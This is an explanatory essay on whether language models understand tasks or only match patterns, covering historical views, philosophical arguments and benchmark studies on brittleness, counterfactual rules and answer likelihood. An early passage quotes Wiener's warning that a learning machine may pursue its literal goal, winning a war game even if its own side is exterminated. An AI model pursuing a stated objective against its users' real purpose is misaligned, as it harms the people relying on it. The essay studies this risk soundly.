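# Whether large language models understand tasks or only follow patterns: evidence on reasoning, planning and tool use

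## What was the old description of AI, and what would refute it?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Since such chatbots became popular in late 2022, researchers have argued over whether the models understand their tasks or only continue patterns from their training text.

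For more than a century, people who wrote about computing machines described them in much the same way, as fast, tireless and exact, but with no grasp of what the work was for. That was a fair description of the machines they had. Experiments can decide whether it also fits language models, but only after someone has broken the description into claims that an experiment could refute.

### The description in its own words

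The earliest version dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She considered the mechanism unerring but conceded that the punched cards carrying its orders might be wrong, so on her account every mistake enters with the instructions. She thought the engine could do more than arithmetic and might compose music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. She began her last note, where she denied the engine any originality, by warning that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then undervalue it once disappointed.

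Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought the part about originality was wrong. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) reported that checkers programs of the late 1950s could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener worried that a machine might be inventive and still pursue exactly the goal it was given. He compared it to the magic in folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200, and the money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that such magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected learning machines to do the same. A machine set to win a war game would win even if its own side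 was exterminated, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

He also explained that people usually get away with vague wishes because they watch intermediate results and turn back when things go wrong. They lose that chance when a machine works too fast or when nobody can inspect it until it has finished.

In *The manager and the moron*, published in McKinsey Quarterly in 1967, the management writer Peter Drucker wrote that the computer "makes no decisions; it only carries out orders". He said it could only output a zero or a one, but could do so "awfully fast". He called it a total moron and considered this its great strength, because a stupid tool forces its user to think.

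In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his fellow AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as accurate descriptions. He wrote that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and should instead call the routine "G0034" and see whether anyone can be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reprints the passage.

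The question of originality, at least, is settled. Lovelace held that the engine could not anticipate mathematical truths, but Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot. That result does not refute Wiener's point, because a machine can find an original way to pursue a goal while misunderstanding the goal itself. Three claims remain from the old description.

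### Three claims that can be tested

The first claim in the old description of AI is that a machine follows instructions literally and misses their purpose. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. A human foreman would notice the unsalable bottles in the warehouse, but the programmed factory may bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

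Refuting the claim that AI takes instructions too literally requires instructions whose wording conflicts with their purpose, given to a model that has not been warned about the conflict. The cases must be new, because language models train on many stories about wishes that go wrong, and a model that avoids the mistake in "The Monkey's Paw" may simply have read the story. The test also needs instructions that are meant literally. People often do mean what they say, and a model that ignores the wording whenever it guesses at a deeper intention will get those instructions wrong.

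A machine is brittle if it fails when a problem it can solve appears in an unfamiliar form. For example, a brittle automated telephone line might cancel an appointment if the caller says "cancel" but fail if the caller says that something has come up on Thursday. Brittleness was a standard complaint about expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the term a little more broadly, for programs that are hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually fail to recognise their own limits. His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists. If a user entered a bacterium missing from its database, it returned "unrecognized response".

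The test for brittleness is to keep the structure of a problem fixed and change its surface details. The most severe version is obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary symbols. For example, a puzzle about lorries and parcels becomes one about objects called X7 and Q2, with the same rules. If a model's score holds, that counts against the claim that it is brittle. Any drop should be compared with the drop in people's scores after the same change, because people rely on familiar names too.

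The third claim is that machines have no task model, meaning no internal account of the goal, the current state of the work and what remains to be done. A cook interrupted by a phone call still knows that dinner is at eight, the onions are in the pan and nobody has started the rice. A basic washing machine will run its whole cycle with an empty drum. Given the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, the medical program MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. MYCIN could not represent the purpose of the treatment, because its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and treatments, but not illness, death or, strictly speaking, patients.

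Behaviour can count against this claim, for instance when a machine skips a step that someone else has already done or abandons a plan that no longer serves the goal. Evidence from the machine's internals can also count against it. A task model is easy to confuse with a world model, which is an internal representation of how some part of the world, such as a board game or a city, is arranged and changes. A system might have an accurate street map but not keep track of where its passenger asked to go.

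### How developers build and run a language model

MYCIN's authors wrote its rules by hand. Nobody writes the rules of a language model. Developers take an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which number in the billions, to make this sum as small as possible:

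L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually appears at position t. The penalty at each position is close to zero if the network gave that token a high probability, and large if it gave it a low one. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Critics have this process in mind when they call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a device that strings words together by statistics and without meaning.

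The formula contains no user or purpose, and later training introduces both. In instruction tuning, developers train the network on requests paired with good responses. They commonly add a stage in which it learns from people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model produces many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable.

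A reasoning model is one that has learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The intermediate text is called its chain of thought. The technique began with prompting. In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt included worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to write out the steps without being prompted. If training checks only the final answer, it does not by itself guarantee that the written steps describe how the model computed that answer.

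Models can also act by making tool calls. A tool call is structured text from the model that other software executes, such as a web search or a short program. The software then returns the result to the model. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and chooses its next action. The harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. For example, when a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test, the model outputs a call to run the test, and the harness runs it and returns the error message. The model then outputs an edit to a file, and the harness saves it. The loop repeats until the test passes or the agent reaches a step limit.

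This arrangement complicates the question of whether the system has a model of its task. The network's parameters usually stay fixed during the job, and the text that the harness feeds back links one step to the next. A to-do list in a file is then part of the system's model of its task, but it is stored outside the network. It may be just as hard to tell how much of a success is due to the network. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that one reason the best systems work is that ordinary software often guides and verifies their outputs. But this cannot be the whole explanation. When the magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether outside software had verified the May 2026 proof, he answered that the model had reasoned as a human would, and that humans do not use proof-checking programs when they reason.

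### Three senses of "understand"

McDermott advised setting aside the word "understand" and asking what the routine does. It helps first to separate three things people mean by the word. Someone who says that a model understands a task may mean that it behaves correctly in new cases, including cases unlike those in its training. They may mean that the model represents the goal and the relevant facts, and that these representations produce its behaviour. Or they may mean that the model has experience, that there is something it is like to be the model grasping the point.

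The old description was about what machines do and how they do it, so only evidence about behaviour and mechanism counts for or against it. Whether a machine has conscious experience is a separate question, because a machine could be a counterexample to all three claims without having any, and one with a rich inner life could still be literal and brittle.

These two can come apart. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues had GPT-4 and two older models multiply numbers and checked each sub-step, an experiment that Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, describes. Sometimes the final answer was right although the steps leading to it were completely wrong. (The old description fares badly here for an unexpected reason. Those models hardly got any four- and five-digit multiplications right, and flawless arithmetic was the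 one gift that everybody from Lovelace to Drucker had granted the machine.)

Someone can also fail a task despite having the knowledge it is meant to test. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not know the toy still exists. Many later psychologists think the infants do know, but forget to search or cannot coordinate the movements. Psychologists call this the difference between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do).

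The best reason to care how a model produces correct answers is that tests cover only a finite sample of situations. A tester who knows how the answers come about has grounds for expecting the next one to be right, even in a case nobody has tested. This knowledge adds less when the tests are broader and more unusual, and it adds little when every answer can be checked easily, as with a computer-verified proof. Bubeck finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do, and his view has some merit. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, without knowing which statistical associations it relies on.

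McDermott's warning should also apply to the sceptics. "Moron", "parrot" and "mere pattern matching" are labels, like "UNDERSTAND", and anyone who uses them should also have to show that they are accurate.

### What makes evidence good

In 1904 admirers hailed a German horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and he appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. He could perform with his trainer absent, which seemed to rule out signals from the trainer, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with questioners whose faces the horse could not see. Hans failed both tests. He had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to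 stop tapping, and he could detect them in Pfungst even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

Nobody had cheated, and the first investigators had run a control. It was a control for fraud, and fraud was the wrong rival explanation.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, used the horse in a December 2025 keynote lecture, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, and in the essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She argues that psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to test minds that may not work like an adult human's, and that AI researchers should borrow their methods. Her six principles are that researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in other things; doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls for rival explanations; vary the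 test items; be curious about mechanisms; distinguish performance from competence; and study failures and welcome negative results.

The second of these is the hardest to follow, as one of Mitchell's own cases shows. In a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, which looked like a preference for kind behaviour. The experimenters had run controls, but in 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scene, infants preferred the hinderer, and when the circle bounced in both scenes the preference disappeared. The original study's first author defended it in 2015 with new experiments. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories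 found no significant preference for the helper. Few claims about language models have received this much scrutiny.

For language models, the most common rival explanation is contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data. As Ananya notes, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known tests, BIG-bench and DROP. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination because companies do not disclose what they train on. Removing exact copies is not enough, because a model can still piece an answer together from similar questions in its training data, without the general ability that the test is supposed to measure. Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval".

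A test can also leak its answers without contamination. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, was meant to require common sense. In one pair of sentences, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. The task is to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so word statistics alone favour the right answer. Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed this in 2021 by giving a language model called RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences, which no one could answer by understanding them. It still got at least 60 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. The experiment applied Pfungst's method to text by removing the information that understanding would need and checking whether the model still answered correctly.

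Failures should be treated with as much suspicion as successes. A model may have the ability being tested but fail because of something incidental, like the infants with the cloth, or it may just be old. Bubeck attributes some well-known negative results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He has an interest in saying so, but every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that failures on particular reasoning tasks, especially by small open models, may not apply to the newest models.

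How much a single result can prove depends on how strong the old claim is. One well-controlled success refutes the claim that no machine can identify the purpose of an instruction beyond its wording, even if machines fail in later tests. A single case can't confirm or refute the weaker claim that machines usually miss the purpose, or miss it too often to work unsupervised. Testing that claim requires measuring how often specific models fail on tasks that are new to them.

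## Can a text predictor understand anything?

Some philosophers and linguists hold that no test could show that a language model understands its task, because a machine that only handles symbols by its nature cannot understand them. They would regard even a perfect score as imitation. The best-known arguments for this view are older than ChatGPT, and they differ on whether such a machine would ever make mistakes.

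### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle criticized programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

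Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he can look up which shapes to send back in response to which, and the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He understands none of them. A computer running a program does only what he does, so it understands none of them either. He later reduced the argument to three premises:

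1. Programs are formal. They operate on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Operating on symbols by shape is not enough to produce contents.

Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Most of the dispute is over whether operating on symbols could ever be enough for understanding. Searle's Chinese room is meant to show that it could not. Critics reply that the man is only one component. A single neuron in an English speaker's brain doesn't understand English either, so the man's ignorance may tell us little about the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. But this persuades only someone who already accepts that a system inside the man can't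 understand anything he doesn't, which is the point at issue. The room does establish the weaker claim that giving the right answers by means of a program is no proof of understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument also gives little support to the claim that language models are literal or brittle. Searle assumed that the room answers perfectly, so his argument doesn't predict mistakes, and a model's mistakes aren't evidence for it. Whether the room understands Chinese largely depends on what "understand" means. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* quotes Melanie Mitchell, who considers reliability and "doing the right thing in a new situation" the core of understanding. By her standard, the room understands Chinese, since it answers even new questions correctly.

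### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument that predicts language models will make mistakes. *Climbing towards NLU* defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because its data contain only form and no system can learn a relation from one side of it.

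Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what one person, B, will reply to the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail. They sent a similar message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its replies were no help.

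Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but this is limited evidence against the argument, because their training text contains a great deal about bears and even discussions of the octopus, whereas the octopus had read only one couple's messages. The argument is weakest in its claim that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other. Text has structure partly because the world it describes has structure, and how much of the world someone could recover from the text is an empirical question.

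Bender and Koller limited their claim to models that learn from form alone, and they allowed that other kinds of data could supply meaning. Developers now also train models on images and on the results of running code, so the argument in its strict form does not cover those models.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender and three colleagues, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Most of the paper concerns the costs of large models and the biases in their training data. Its famous passage describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". The paper adds that readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to a text having a mind behind it.

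That is a good warning against taking fluency as evidence of understanding. But the 2021 paper took the absence of meaning from the octopus argument and did not test for it. "Without any reference to meaning" fairly describes the training formula, which contains only tokens and probabilities. We can't infer from the formula whether the phrase also describes what the network computes after training, just as we can't infer what goes on in an animal's head from the fact that evolution selects only for reproduction.

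### Prediction, relations and competence

Predicting text well may require a model of what the text describes. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the next word, a reader has to have followed the plot. This gives a reason to expect more than word statistics, but only where no simpler method works as well. For example, a network might instead learn that the first suspect is seldom guilty. Researchers have found internal models of a board game in networks trained only on lists of moves, so such models can form, but researchers have to check for them in each case.

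In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody can point at a mortgage, for example, but people understand the word by knowing how mortgages relate to houses, banks, debts and missed payments. A text predictor could in principle learn those relations. Piantadosi and Hill concluded that researchers cannot tell from a model's design or training data whether it has meanings, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

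The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a difficulty with this view in 1990. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown characters, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they refer to. The same relations between words might also fit more than one possible world. Piantadosi and Hill's account works best for abstract concepts, such as mortgages, and worst for sensory ones, such as the smell of coffee.

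The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that there can be "competence without comprehension", contrary to what the critics and many of their opponents assume. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and Alan Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many such competences working together. So neither a model's good answers nor the mindlessness of each multiplication inside it is enough to show whether it comprehends what it says.

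### Reading nonsense

If models only string together words that tend to occur together, they should fail to interpret passages made of new words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in English passages with random, pronounceable nonsense. They kept the word order, grammatical words, endings such as "-ed" and numerals, then asked models to translate the result into normal English. In one unpublished story, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given this sentence and the similarly altered text around it, a model returned "He dragged a spare chair".

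Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned a paragraph on American law into a nearly correct account of how federal law overrides state law, but it gave the example as cigarette warnings instead of hearing aid labels. The paragraph came from a published paper, so the model may have trained on it. To rule this out, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used a sports report on the day it was published. Gemini identified American football, the offer of a one-year contract and most of the sentence structure, helped by figures such as "88" and "884". But it named the wrong teams and changed "seven years of relative mediocrity" to seasons of steady growth, reversing the writer's point.

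OpenAI's o3 recovered the general situation in a new Reddit post but got the subject wrong. The writer had asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, while o3's version had a shopper wondering about the flavouring MSG from a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored a single word, "Netherlands", the translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef, and the rest followed the original closely.

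They also replaced every content word in the legal paragraph with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro still produced a paragraph about federal and state law, and restored the name Massachusetts. The state could not be identified from grammar alone, so the model seems to have drawn on stored information, either the passage itself or the history of American tobacco regulation.

These are worked examples, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas postponed their full results. They believe people do worse at this task, but the paper contains no measured comparison. Even so, statistics about neighbouring words can't easily explain the sports report, since the model had none for "dwoiseed" or "plonges". It had to combine grammar, numbers and knowledge of what sports reporters write about. This is some evidence that relations among words carry a good deal of content, as Piantadosi and Hill supposed, but it doesn't answer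 Harnad, because the models already knew English and were decoding a disguised version of it.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is part of intelligence rather than an alternative to it, and that people also rely on it, for example when they read blurred or misspelt words. Anyone who calls what a model does "mere" pattern matching therefore has to justify the word "mere". If a pattern can be as abstract as "somebody buys something doubtful and asks strangers whether to eat it", then saying that a model only matches patterns rules out almost nothing.

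Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, avoid this problem by testing the specific claim that word co-occurrence and surface grammar explain everything a model does. They described invented languages with unusual rules, gave no examples, and asked for text that would be statistically unlikely if it followed the rules. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five models or settings, including GPT-4o and a Llama model without instruction training. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though many others reverted towards ordinary-looking text. These results refute the specific claim, but Zimmerman and colleagues don't say they amount to humanlike understanding.

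Sceptics can also make their claim specific. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models score well on questions similar to their training examples, but their scores fall quickly on questions from other sources. Lappin infers that the models rely on pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. Here "pattern recognition" means skill that doesn't transfer, which is the old charge of brittleness and can be refuted by experiment.

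### How much one pass can compute

Computer scientists have also proved limits on what transformers, the networks behind most language models, can compute, whatever they have learned. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions and updates its own numbers, all at the same time. A longer text adds positions but not layers, so one pass through the network, which produces one token, can contain only a fixed number of consecutive steps.

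Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and somebody keeps swapping two of them. With one written line per swap, the game looks like this:

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 4 | C B D A E |
| 1 and 5 | E B D A C |
| 2 and 4 | E A D B C |

Each line depends only on the line above and one swap, so no line is harder than any other. A game of n swaps takes n lines. A model that writes out the lines runs new forward passes for each one and can read the previous line.

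The model has to get from the list of swaps to E A D B C in one pass, without writing down any intermediate steps. If it handled one swap per layer, it would run out of layers on a long list. A better method is to merge neighbouring swaps. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 3 to position 1, the one in 4 to 3 and the one in 1 to 4. The last two exchange 1 with 5 and 2 with 4. A second round combines these two results to give the answer. Merging n swaps takes about log₂ n rounds, which is 10 for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with n while the number of layers stays the same, so this method also fails when the list is long enough.

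Some tasks have a shortcut that avoids the growth. For example, counting the flips of a coin and checking whether the total is even shows whether the coin is heads up. Shortcuts of fixed depth exist for up to four cups, but none is known for five.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. David Barrington had proved in 1989 that following five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is as hard as any problem in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ contains even one problem outside TC⁰, then following the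 five objects is also outside TC⁰, and no such transformer can do it in one pass for sequences of rearrangements of every length.

That "if" is a conjecture, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026, but this one appears to have been still open in late November. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, dated 18 November, calls it a standard conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and it is not among them. A standard conjecture can still be false. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recalls that researchers had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the difficulty of certain logic problems, until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it.

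The limit doesn't depend on the conjecture if the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) collects results showing that such transformers can at most track variables that a program overwrites with set values, which is not enough to track five cups.

Written steps remove the obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that, with a slight change to the standard design, a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough to track any system with finitely many states, five cups included. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in the input length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. (Even meaningless filler text helps some models, so the content of the steps may not account for the whole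 gain.)

These proofs concern what some setting of the parameters could do with inputs of unlimited length. Training may not find that setting, and actual inputs are limited, so the proofs explain less about actual failures than people often suppose. Lee gave a model with 27 billion parameters two rearrangements of five items. It got 3 of 100 cases right without written steps and 96 with them. Two rearrangements need hardly any depth, so the theorem can't explain the 97 failures, and Lee warns against that interpretation. The model had mostly copied the latest rearrangement as its answer.

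Lee also ran a version of the cup game in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached the right answer by reasoning on all five documents, while four of the other seven models solved none. The length of Sonnet's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps, from about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,700 for 1,000, as one would expect if it was keeping a written record.

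None of this shows whether a model understands what a swap is. A person who watches 1,000 swaps without pencil and paper will also lose track, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't understand the game. Success doesn't prove understanding either. On 15 of these documents, Lee also tried a regular expression, which is a simple text-search pattern, with a small program that carried out the swaps it found, and together they got all 15 right.

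## Do models still succeed when the wording changes?

To test for brittleness, researchers take a problem that a model solves reliably and change its surface details without changing the method needed to solve it. A lower score shows that the model relies on the familiar form only if the new version is no harder than the original. Much of the dispute over these experiments is about whether the new versions are harder.

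Addition in base nine is a good example. In base nine, 27 means two nines and seven ones, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, we first add 7 and 2, which make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, and the answer is 100. (In base ten, this is 25 + 56 = 81, or nine nines.) Anyone who understands carrying can do this, though perhaps slowly, but a system that has only memorised base-ten sums will write 89, which is the answer in base ten.

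### New rules for familiar tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks with changed rules. GPT-4 got all 1,000 two-digit additions right in base ten, but 23.4 per cent right in base nine, or 38.6 per cent when prompted to think step by step.

To check whether GPT-4 knew what base nine was, the researchers asked it which number follows a given number, since someone who knows that 20 follows 18 in base nine knows when to carry. It got 90 per cent of these right. Each of the other tasks had a similar check. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent, with step-by-step prompting.

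| Task | Change | Usual rules | Changed rules | Check on changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98 | 39 | 90 |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74 | 25 | 91 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 99 | 83 | 97 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88 | 54 | 100 |
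| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98 | 9 | 100 |

GPT-4 was tested on whether it could tell legal chess openings from illegal ones when the knights and bishops had new starting positions. Half of the openings were legal, so random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 could state the new starting positions, but it scored barely above 50%.

Performance depended heavily on how common the new rule was. GPT-4 added more accurately in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but rare. This suggests that it had, at least to some extent, learned addition separately for each base it had seen.

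But the model must have learned more than a list of base-ten sums, because a single worked example raised its score in base eight from 60 to 97 per cent, and sixteen examples raised its score in base nine to 88 per cent. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the changed ones, and Google's PaLM-2 scored higher with the compass turned round (91 per cent) than with the usual one (84 per cent). Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

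They also conceded that the changed tasks may have been slightly harder, because sums in base nine have more digits on average and base eleven needs an extra symbol. They assumed without testing that people would cope with the new rules given enough time.

They called these tasks "counterfactual", but *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) disputes the name. To answer a true counterfactual question, such as whether a shop would have made a profit at a lower price, we may first have to infer something hidden from what happened. Base-nine addition only requires applying a stated rule. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 93 per cent right when it only had to apply a change and 69 per cent when it first had to infer a hidden quantity. By then, at least in problems of this kind, applying a stated change was the easier part.

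Small models still have trouble when a new rule contradicts what they learned in training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent under contrary-to-fact rules, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. Nobody appears to have rerun the eleven tasks on the leading models of 2026. Models that settle open problems in mathematics can probably add in base nine, but it was hard to predict from GPT-4's other abilities that it would fail with a reversed compass.

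### Likely and unlikely answers

Researchers can also keep a task the same and vary how familiar its correct answer is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One of the eleven tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding means counting back the same number of places, which works the same whether or not the message is sensible. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. In another task, it reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53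 per cent when it was not.

How common the task was also mattered. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common in internet text than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

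The apocalypse sentence is good English, which helps to explain the error. A text predictor can use both the coded letters and its knowledge of what people tend to write. If it decodes the letters unreliably, it can end up relying on that knowledge instead. The letters in a cipher completely determine the answer, so guessing what is likely leads to errors when the message is unusual.

These models had little training in reasoning. A year later the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. Some of the gap returned when the tasks got harder. For example, when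 every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

The effect of answer probability was more persistent. On the cipher, accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. The model also tended to use more tokens on unlikely answers, so these were harder for it even when it got them right.

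In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". Its written reasoning therefore showed the preference for likely text, although it kept the right answer. When asked to encode a text, it wrote correct intermediate steps but gave a wrong final answer. Both results come from single queries, so they don't establish how often either behavior occurs.

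### School mathematics and the small kiwis

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. They tested 25 models, most of them small and open.

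Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suspected contamination, and also proposed that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate the steps of solutions in their training data.

The evidence for a general drop turned out to be weak. A model that does badly on one problem will fail many of its fifty versions, so those versions are not independent tests. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between problems. Only 8 of those models showed a statistically significant change.

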